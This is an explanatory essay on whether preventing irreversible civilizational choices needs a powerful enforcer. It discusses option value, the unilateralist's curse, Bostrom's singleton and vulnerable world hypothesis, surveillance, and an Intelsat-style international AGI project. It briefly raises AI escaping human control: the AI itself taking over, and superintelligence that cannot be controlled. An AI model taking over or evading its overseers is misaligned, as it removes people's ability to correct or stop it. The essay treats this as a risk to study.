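# Does keeping a civilization's options open require concentrated power?

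## What it means to keep a civilization's options open, and why one actor can close them

A civilization keeps its options open when it avoids, for now, steps that would permanently narrow the futures it can choose between. Such steps might include releasing an engineered organism that spreads by itself, letting whoever arrives first claim the resources of space, and building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything. A single government, company or laboratory may be able to take one of these steps for everyone. Stopping it seems to require an enforcer, a body that can prevent others from taking forbidden steps, either by force or by controlling what they need. But an enforcer strong enough to do this may be impossible to remove, in which case creating it would itself be a step to avoid. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have given at least five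 answers to this problem.

### What an open option is worth

The economic theory started with land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) argued that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs sometimes lowers its net benefit, and that an efficient policy will then usually restrict the project. The simplest version of the model is in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997). An owner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. Nobody knows what the land will be worth in the second period, either wild or developed, until that period begins.

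In the second period, wild land yields a benefit B(0) and developed land yields B(1). An owner who preserves the land now and chooses later can expect E[max{B(0), B(1)}], because she will see both values before taking the higher one. An owner who must decide today can expect only max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}, the higher of the two averages. The first amount is never less than the second, and the difference is the option value, which is what it is worth to keep a choice available until more is known. This holds even for an owner who has no aversion to risk and cares only about expected money.

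Suppose that a permanent step is equally likely to turn out to be worth +10 or -8, and that not taking it is worth 0. Taking it now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (-8) = +1, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. An actor who waits to learn which it is will take the step only in the good case, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5 before subtracting any loss from delay. The option value is the difference, 4, and waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is smaller than that. If the actor could reverse the step without loss, waiting would gain nothing, because she could take the step, see the result, and undo it if it was bad.

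Irreversibility and uncertainty alone do not make delay worthwhile. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, adds that there must be something to learn by waiting. It also warns that acting and waiting can both be irreversible. Money sunk into controlling climate change cannot be recovered, but damage to the climate cannot be undone either. The value of the option is therefore an empirical question. A study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, which the chapter cites, found that option value mattered considerably less to the decision than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. For a whole civilization, the gap between the good and bad outcomes is much greater, which favors waiting, but it is less clear whether waiting would teach it what it needs to know.

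### Lock-in and the long reflection

Losing options at this scale is called lock-in, meaning an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. The definition follows a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The philosopher William MacAskill calls it the best he knows in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He objects to the more natural definition, a state that nobody can escape, because it leaves out the central case of a ruler who could change course but never will. The broader definition is vague about how large the drop in uncertainty must be. It also allows for continued change after lock-in. For example, which country becomes dominant after superintelligence arrives could settle much of the far future even if that country's system of government later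 changed radically. Some lock-ins would be welcome under this definition, such as one that permanently ruled out nuclear war.

The long reflection is the best-known proposal that requires keeping options open for a long time. It is a period in which humanity is safe, avoids irreversible steps and works out what it values. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats it as one version of a more general goal, a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* gives estimates of how long the reflection should last, from thousands to millions of years. It also records the objection that reaching such safety would itself require irreversible decisions, including some on global governance.

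Such long periods make the task much harder. Ord puts "existential security", a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, before the reflection. The reason, given in the forum post *What is existential security*, is that even a very small yearly risk makes catastrophe practically certain in the end if it never falls. A chance of 1 in 10,000 each year that somebody takes a ruinous step adds up to about 63% over 10,000 years.

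### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the episode in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a general problem. When several actors can each take a step alone, and each relies on its own estimate of whether the step would be good for everyone, the group will take harmful steps too often.

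Their model has N actors and a step whose true value is negative. Each actor sees the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one actor's error is large enough to make the step look good, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the N goes ahead is

P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased toward action, but the actor with the most optimistic estimate determines what happens. That estimate gets worse as the group grows. In a vote, the middle estimate would determine the outcome, and it tends to get better as the group grows. In one example, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decline and one sprays. If each of twenty actors has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful step worthwhile, someone takes it with probability 1 - 0.95^20, or about 64%.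 With five actors the figure is 23%, and with a hundred it is above 99%.

The 64% assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but real actors read the same research and hire advisers from the same schools. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how shared errors affect a group that acts once a given number of members approve. The unilateralist case is a group that needs only one approval. As the correlation approaches 1, the group behaves like a single member, so the 64% would fall toward 5%. Li and Hai also measured the correlation among AI models from different developers' families and found it to be around 0.6 for openly available models. Twenty actors with that correlation and a 5% error rate would take the harmful step about 29% of the time.

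So correlation between errors weakens the curse, but it also makes the obvious remedy, voting on the step, less reliable. If errors are independent, the probability that a majority of the twenty is wrong is below one in a billion. At a correlation of 0.6, even an infinitely large committee would be wrong about 1.7% of the time by Li and Hai's formula, because extra voters can't correct a mistake they share.

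Which case is more realistic depends on the subject. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, doubted that a single city would ever start cooling the planet against the wishes of the rest of the world. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) pointed out that negotiations and regulators already pool many actors' estimates and handle most ordinary cases. He expected the curse to cause trouble where society lacks this protection: rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. He placed future AI in all three. There is little data on rare disasters, so estimates rely on models and differ widely between actors. This is close to the independent case, and it arises where mistakes are hardest to recover from.

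One objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes that concession central to its case against them. They reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies deferred too much to authority, so the curse happened to offset an opposite fault. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that the many victories of science may amount to a single large bet that paid off, which would make them weaker evidence than their number suggests. A simpler reply for the present question is that the historical record consists of steps that civilization survived, and most of the bad ones allowed some repair, so it provides little evidence about steps that allow none.

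Well-meaning actors could, in principle, avoid the unilateralist's curse without an enforcer. Each could demand a wider margin before acting. In one version of the model, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when it estimates that the step is better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of the estimation error. They could also decide by majority vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would help because the group would no longer have several separate chances to err. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended work on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines the following year.

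But such rules work only if everyone follows them. Bostrom and colleagues themselves describe a case in which four of five nations agree to be bound by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Their model also leaves out actors who would gain from a step that harms the rest. The curse also works in reverse when any single actor can block a joint project, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. If an agreement to protect everyone needs everyone's signature, one actor's misjudgment can block it too.

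### The dilemma

The argument that options will close whatever a civilization does has five premises.

1. Some steps are irreversible and would close off a large part of the future.
2. Several actors can each take such a step alone.
3. Without enforcement, sooner or later one of them will.
4. Enforcement needs concentrated power.
5. Concentrated power is hard to reverse.

If all five premises are true, a civilization with dispersed power keeps its options open only until someone closes them, but concentrating power also risks closing them. The curse supports the third premise, and this support grows stronger as the number of capable actors increases and their judgments diverge. The idea of an all-powerful enforcer gives some support to the fifth, because *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, whose powers include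 preventing any threat to its own supremacy.

The list also assumes that open options are worth what must be given up to keep them. The economist Robin Hanson, for one, disagreed with MacAskill's book on the long-term future over its fear of lock-in, in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. The five main answers differ as follows.

| Answer | What it denies | What its defenders have to show |
|---|---|---|
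| A single global enforcer | No premise; it accepts permanent power as the price | A permanent enforcer can leave most other options open |
| A leading coalition with temporary powers | Premise 5 | The coalition will hand its power back |
| Mutual restraint among rivals | Premise 4 | Rivals can watch and punish one another with nobody above them |
| Defensive technology with dispersed power | Premise 2, as a lasting fact | Protection can become so cheap that no single actor's step settles matters for everyone |
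| Letting change run | The unstated assumption | Holding change back costs more than the options are worth |

### Two risks to compare

Anyone who accepts the unstated assumption has to weigh the probability and cost of unilateral closure against the probability and cost of a guardian who never leaves. Let u be the chance that someone closes the future's options if there is no guardian, r the chance that it happens anyway under a guardian, and g the chance that the guardian stays for good. Let L be the loss from unilateral closure and M the loss from a permanent guardian. Leaving aside running costs, a guardian is worth having if

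(u - r) × L > g × M.

In the earlier figures, each of twenty actors has a 5% chance of misjudging the harmful step. A guardian who decides for all of them and is just as likely to misjudge it cuts the risk from 64% to 5%, because there is one chance to err instead of twenty. If the harmful step and a guardian who never leaves would be equally great losses, the guardian is worth having as long as the chance that it never leaves is below 59%. If the actors' judgments have a correlation of 0.6, the risk without a guardian is only 29%, and the limit drops to 24%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the case for a guardian depends on how much the actors would have disagreed.

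The losses are unlikely to be equal. Unilateral closure could range from a ruined ecosystem to extinction, which leaves no options. A permanent guardian that forbade a handful of steps and otherwise let people live as they liked would remove few options. A permanent tyranny could remove nearly all of them, and the usual remedies for bad government would be missing, because there would be no rival state to overtake it and nowhere for its subjects to flee.

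Installing a guardian is a permanent step taken under uncertainty, so Arrow and Fisher's reasoning is a case for waiting to learn more. But someone may do something irreversible during the wait. The OECD chapter describes the same double irreversibility in climate policy.

A guardian could also emerge without anyone deciding to build one. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that if AI research done by AI leads to fast and sustained progress, the country, international project, or potentially even company that controls the resulting superintelligence might become something like a world government without anyone having planned it. The actor that took the unilateral step would then also be the permanent guardian. The right-hand side of the comparison should therefore include only the amount by which deliberately building a guardian raises the chance of this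 outcome. A guardian that reliably kept others from seizing such a position might even lower that chance.

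## The case for a single global enforcer

The most direct answer to the dilemma is to accept a guardian that may be permanent and have it forbid a few ruinous steps while leaving most other choices open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the main concept in a 2005 paper and the main argument in a 2019 paper, but neither paper concludes that the world should build such a guardian.

### What a singleton is and what it could do

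A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might require its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people followed it and could tell who else did, outsiders would gain by joining, and it could spread to everyone without a world government.

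A universal moral code complicates the dilemma's fourth premise, that enforcement needs concentrated power, because everybody would have the power to reward and punish. Someone could therefore agree that civilization needs a singleton and still reject a world state. Most of the dispute is about a narrower kind of singleton, a body strong enough to stop everyone else.

All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom lists four that might otherwise be unsolvable. The first is arms races. The second is a race to colonize space that wastes resources. In the third, one state or group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against the rest of humanity. In the fourth, evolutionary pressure pushes the population toward a future nobody would want. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits and behaviors succeed in competition.

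He acknowledges several drawbacks. A singleton turning bad would be worse than one state among many doing so, because the whole civilization would turn bad with no outside rivals to correct it. A good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping different kinds of society within it. Some singletons would also add costly layers of bureaucracy, and creating one by force could be dangerous if its opponents still had significant power.

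Bostrom also thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. If he is right, the choice is mostly about which singleton forms and how.

### The older argument about a world state

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power above them have good reason to create one, because their lives are miserable without it. States have no common power above them either, so the same reasoning seems to call for a world state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Hobbes did not go that far because he thought that states protect their subjects' livelihoods, which makes a world of rival states much less miserable than a world of unprotected individuals. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre extended the argument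 in 1713, proposing an irrevocable federation of Europe's princes, with a permanent congress to settle disputes and a joint war against any member that defied it. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022), an essay from an advocacy group called the Streit Council, argues that a world government follows from Hobbes's own philosophy.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau found Saint-Pierre's plan perfectly rational, but thought that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might immediately do more harm than the federation would prevent for ages. Immanuel Kant objected to the result. He wrote that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" before collapsing into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free republics, although he also saw a world republic as an ideal. Pauline Kleingeld reads him as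 opposing only the violent creation of a world state. *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state* argues that violent origins cannot be what makes a state despotic, since Kant conceded that civil society usually began with violence too.

Hobbes did not call for a sovereign above states because he thought states could protect their people. Nuclear weapons weakened that argument, because a state can no longer reliably protect its people from attack. In 1946, Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The political scientist Daniel Deudney later argued that nuclear weapons make states as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he now rejects a world state in favor of mutual restraint.

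### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), extends the worry from one weapon to anything people might invent. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot return a drawn ball to the urn.

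Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. To persuade his colleagues to keep quiet, he would have had to tell them why, and others would have made the discovery anyway. No government could remove all the glass and metal from the world. In Bostrom's optimistic version, bombs destroy many cities and the survivors live with informants, police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, the destruction ends only when nobody is left who can build a bomb.

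The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
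- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many follow their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He sets the bar there because an event of that size might already justify drastic prevention. But civilization could recover from such a disaster with most of its long-run options intact, whereas a permanent enforcer would by definition remain. The case for an enforcer as a way to keep options open therefore needs the stronger version he also defines, in which the default outcome is extinction or permanent ruin, which fewer technologies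 could cause.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by what goes wrong, and the remedy differs from one type to the next.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
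| 2b | A great many actors gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors would go ahead | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution and better risk assessment |

Whether a technology is Type 1 depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, civilization would probably not last more than a few years. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

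A Type 2a case can end in destruction even if nobody wants it. During the Cold War, each superpower could strike back after an attack, largely because its missile submarines were hard to find. If the submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that fired first would have been far better off, and each side's fear of the other could have led to war. Bostrom also puts a race to build superintelligence in this class. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

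Type 0 dangers come from bad luck. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they happened to be right. An enforcer can do little about this type because it cannot forbid a danger that nobody has noticed.

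### Why smaller measures fall short

Bostrom first considers several remedies less drastic than policing and governance. He thinks each can help in some cases, but none would work in general.

Giving up technology altogether would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing, and he regards the permanent stagnation that would follow as itself an existential catastrophe. He supports a more selective policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and advises scientists to avoid work on cheaper uranium enrichment, for example. But this policy would mainly delay the danger, and it offers no lasting solution if destruction remains easier than protection even at the limits of technology.

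Changing people's motives works best in Type 2a cases, where a few governments matter. A safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives does little about Type 1 cases. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. He estimates that halving that number would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. He assumes that a new weapon that lets one person kill at least a million is about as likely to kill one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of attackers then helps only if the weapon's deadliness falls within a particular factor of two. The range from one million deaths to everyone spans almost four factors of ten, and a factor of two covers about 8% of that range on a logarithmic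 scale.

Moral improvement would do little to prevent Type 2b disasters, for a similar reason. Suppose an act saves each person some share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. If people became so much more altruistic that they would give up 2% of their income to avoid doing harm, instead of 1%, that would prevent disaster only if the act saved them between 1% and 2%.

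More targeted measures also have gaps. Secrecy fails when somebody else makes the same discovery. Controls on materials fail when the materials are already widely available, and the threat of punishment does not deter people who do not mind getting caught. One actor's caution does not stop others from taking risks. Still, Bostrom suggests that practical efforts might begin with partial protections, such as background checks in some laboratories and closer tracking of biological materials.

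The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), thinks that this dismisses control of technology too quickly. Repairing a car seems hopeless to a driver who knows nothing about engines, but not to a mechanic with a good mental map of the parts. He proposes a similar map of possible technologies, so that people could identify Bostrom's "black balls" in advance and avoid inventing them. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's policies. It would help most with hidden dangers, which an enforcer is least able to prevent. But the map would also show would-be destroyers where to look, and Bostrom had already warned that risk assessment can produce dangerous information. Even with a perfect map, someone would still have to stop people from developing the technologies it marked as dangerous.

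### Policing within states and governance between them

The two remaining remedies address different problems. Preventive policing would let a state stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, including people no punishment would deter. Global governance would let the world solve its most serious coordination problems even when states have strong reasons to cheat or refuse to join.

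Type 1 vulnerabilities require preventive policing because one missed attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Type 2b vulnerabilities usually do not, since greenhouse gases build up slowly and a state can penalize polluters afterward. In Type 2a cases, stronger domestic control might even make matters worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states relied on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

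The argument extends to global enforcement when one state's refusal to police its citizens endangers everyone. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that would let a single malicious person kill billions. If one country refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy, it would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists, however well governed it was in other ways. He writes that it would be unacceptable for even a single state to hold out in such a case. This is the argument's strongest support for the claim that enforcement needs concentrated power.

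The body he describes has narrower tasks than a full world government. It must prevent wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst tragedies of the commons, but could leave states to disagree about the rest. Under the hypothesis, even a single superpower would be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. But a body that can stop any state from arming against it already has most of a singleton's power to protect its own supremacy, whatever limits its charter sets.

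### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both humans and machines watch the officers for abuse.

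He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. That holds only if world output exceeds $14,000 per person. In 2019, when the paper appeared, about 7.7 billion people produced roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, or $11,400 each, so the system would have cost about 1.2% of GDP. At purchasing-power rates, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, output was roughly $135 trillion, or $17,500 each, and the system would have cost 0.8%. Market rates are better for pricing cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing-power rates are better for local officers' wages. The claim is therefore about right, and growth and inflation since 2019 have brought even the market-rate figure close to 1%.

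In a country that produces only $1,000 per person, however, the tags would take 14% of GDP, so richer countries would have to pay for them. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the system would cost.

### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom does not say that the world should build the panopticon. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that it is true. He leaves out most of the reasons against them because they are already well known, and he does not judge which side is stronger overall. He does mention that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion and make people afraid to be unconventional, and that a world government might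 come to follow a pernicious ideology and never allow experiments that would show a better way.

Bostrom does argue against waiting for a black ball to appear. Everybody recognized the danger of nuclear war, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A reliable surveillance system would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. One possibility is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. This would keep the option of using it available, but building it may itself be irreversible. Bostrom quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too tempting a tool in the wrong hands. He suggests that it should need permission from several independent parties to operate. He adds that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis.

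### Objections

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) objected that it left out the downsides of stronger governance. He argued that anyone who looks for new and unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should look just as hard for new and unfamiliar harms. He also doubted that small groups are becoming more dangerous, since he had never seen a data series showing this. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg had rated the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about equal on one index of lethality per dollar.

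Bostrom could reply that his argument needs no trend, because the record would look the same until somebody drew a black ball. This is fair, but it means the record cannot confirm the hypothesis, which leaves its probability largely to judgment. Hanson worried about this kind of reasoning. Legal experts warn against writing law around extreme cases, and it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that call for less.

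Defenders of political liberty and rapid technological progress, which they group as Enlightenment values, have attacked the argument more broadly. Some of them misread Bostrom as saying that even a slight belief in the hypothesis requires constant surveillance of everyone. He ties the strength of the case to the hypothesis's probability, and his demand that every state take part concerns the imagined pathogen. Their better argument is that dangerous inventions have antidotes, and that faster research would bring more vaccines and better protective equipment as well as more weapons. One reply is that a technology with a timely antidote is not a black ball, since a black ball devastates civilization by default, but that leaves open whether black balls exist. A better reply is that an antidote may come too late, because an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine has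 to reach billions of people.

The same critics doubt that an enforcer would use its power as intended. Many governments could abolish harmful farm subsidies but choose to keep them. A global enforcer would have reasons to stockpile the weapons it denied to others and to suppress harmless research that threatened its position. Bostrom says that effective global governance would trivially solve the problem of a safe first strike by prohibiting the strike, and he allows that the governing body might keep its own nuclear arsenal. By "effective" he may already mean a body that acts on the problem. But then he is describing what a well-behaved enforcer could do, without estimating how likely a real one is to behave that way. If good behavior is unlikely, the chance of disaster under an enforcer stays high, and the case for having one weakens.

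The last objection, from Ćirković, is that surveillance could increase the number of people who want a global catastrophe. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want one for its own sake, and that this small group is probably less competent than terrorists with political goals, who may be open to negotiation. Ćirković argues that the number is not fixed. He names the effect of surveillance on it after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If totalitarian rule produces people like her, then an enforcer that drifts toward totalitarianism creates some of the danger it was meant to prevent. Ćirković supports this with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarian ideology, but does not estimate the size of the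 effect.

A rough calculation shows when it would matter if surveillance created more attackers. Suppose 8,000 would-be destroyers each make one attempt, and the panopticon stops 99% of them. The 80 who get through would cause the 1.2 billion deaths that count as devastation if each killed 15 million people. If surveillance doubled the number of attackers, 160 would get through, and each would need to kill only 7.5 million. The doubling would therefore be decisive only for weapons that kill between 7.5 million and 15 million people per attack. The panopticon has the least room for error against technologies that could close off the future for good. If one person could use a pathogen to kill billions, the failure rate would matter more than the number of attackers. Even if the panopticon stopped 99.99% of the original 8,000, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 55%.

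## The case for a leading coalition with temporary powers

The main drawback of a global enforcer is that it might never give up its power. One alternative is a group of allied states that gets far enough ahead in AI to slow down safely, shares control among its members, and gives up its special position on a set date. Supporters accept that enforcement needs concentrated power but think it can be temporary.

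### How the first AGI project could become a world government

The proposal starts from a prediction that the first project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do almost all human work, might end up governing the world. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen.

The project first has to decide whom its AGI obeys. The obvious choice is its own governing board, which would settle anything unclear in a written constitution and could also amend it. The AGI then takes over AI research. This could cause an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress that leads to superintelligence. The project might then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine the project automating more than 99% of the economy, disarming other militaries without bloodshed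 and claiming the resources of space. It could then choose whether to hand power back, for instance by publishing its models.

MacAskill and Hadshar present this as one possibility among several. Progress might hit bottlenecks, competitors might catch up, or the AI itself might take over. The outcome also depends on who builds AGI. A company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government can monitor and seize it. If a single government built AGI, other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A consortium of governments would be harder to resist, since it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. So the kind of project they go on to favor is also the most likely to become a world government.

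Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this general outlook the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect even a small lead to become insurmountable once AI does the research, because the gap would keep growing. The doctrine assumes that people can keep superintelligence under control. If they can't, the project's voting rules and the end date of its mandate would hardly matter.

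### Why the project should be shared and temporary

If the first AGI project might become a world government, its internal rules could matter more than any national constitution. MacAskill and Hadshar think that this possibility strengthens the case for six features:

- **Government leadership.** Nobody designed company boards to govern political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. A government would probably take over a private project anyway, but in haste and without its allies.
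- **Several governments.** If one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it.
- **A coalition of democracies.** The United States is unlikely to give a global body so much power. It might also be more open to authoritarianism: a survey in 24 countries found that 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.
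- **An interim arrangement.** People would design a better permanent one after more thought, and with help from advanced AI.
- **Fixed, weighted votes.** If votes followed population, a country could seize power by rapidly creating digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.
- **Guarantees to outsiders.** Countries that fear a world government might steal the models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack data centers. They need a large share of the benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty.

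MacAskill and Hadshar call these views "weakly held". They argue only that the prospect of a world government makes each feature more desirable than it would otherwise be, and they acknowledge counterarguments. For example, a government-led project might concentrate power even more than a private one, because governments face fewer checks than companies.

They support the second feature with a simple model. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses, and n leaders would have to conspire to make the project autocratic. The chance that all of them would want to is 0.2^n, which is 0.16% for four leaders. This assumes that the leaders' impulses are independent, but democracies often influence one another and respond to the same crises. If the correlation were 0.6, as in the earlier example of the twenty actors, the chance would be almost 5%, about thirty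 times higher. That is still much lower than 20%, but it is not negligible for an autocracy that might be permanent. The model also assumes that the project's rules require four governments to agree.

### The Intelsat precedent

MacAskill and Hadshar's main precedent is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. They tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

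In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It could have built a satellite network alone. The telephone company AT&T planned one, but it would have served mainly rich countries, and the US government wanted to win influence in poor ones. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, and told it to build a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

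Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. That share would shrink as new members joined, but the rules kept it from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

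The United States promised to renegotiate in return for early control. Talks opened in Washington in February 1969, the year the network achieved global coverage. They continued through three conferences, and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia became the basis of the final text. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, eight and a half years after the interim ones. They capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's management role after a transition that lasted until 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. Intelsat later lost business to regional systems and fiber-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

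The United States gave up its majority on schedule, but it had expected its lead to shrink. The Europeans lacked the technology for a rival system in 1964 but would be in a stronger position later. The American negotiators cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and knowingly traded later influence for control over them.

### An Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill drafts a treaty based on the precedent. He tentatively favors such a project, though he expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would stop training the most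 advanced models outside the project. Non-members that also refrained from training such models would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

| | Interim Intelsat (1964) | Definitive Intelsat (1973) | MacAskill's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
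| US share of votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Who does the work | COMSAT manages outside contractors | Intelsat takes over management by 1979 | One or more AI companies under contract |
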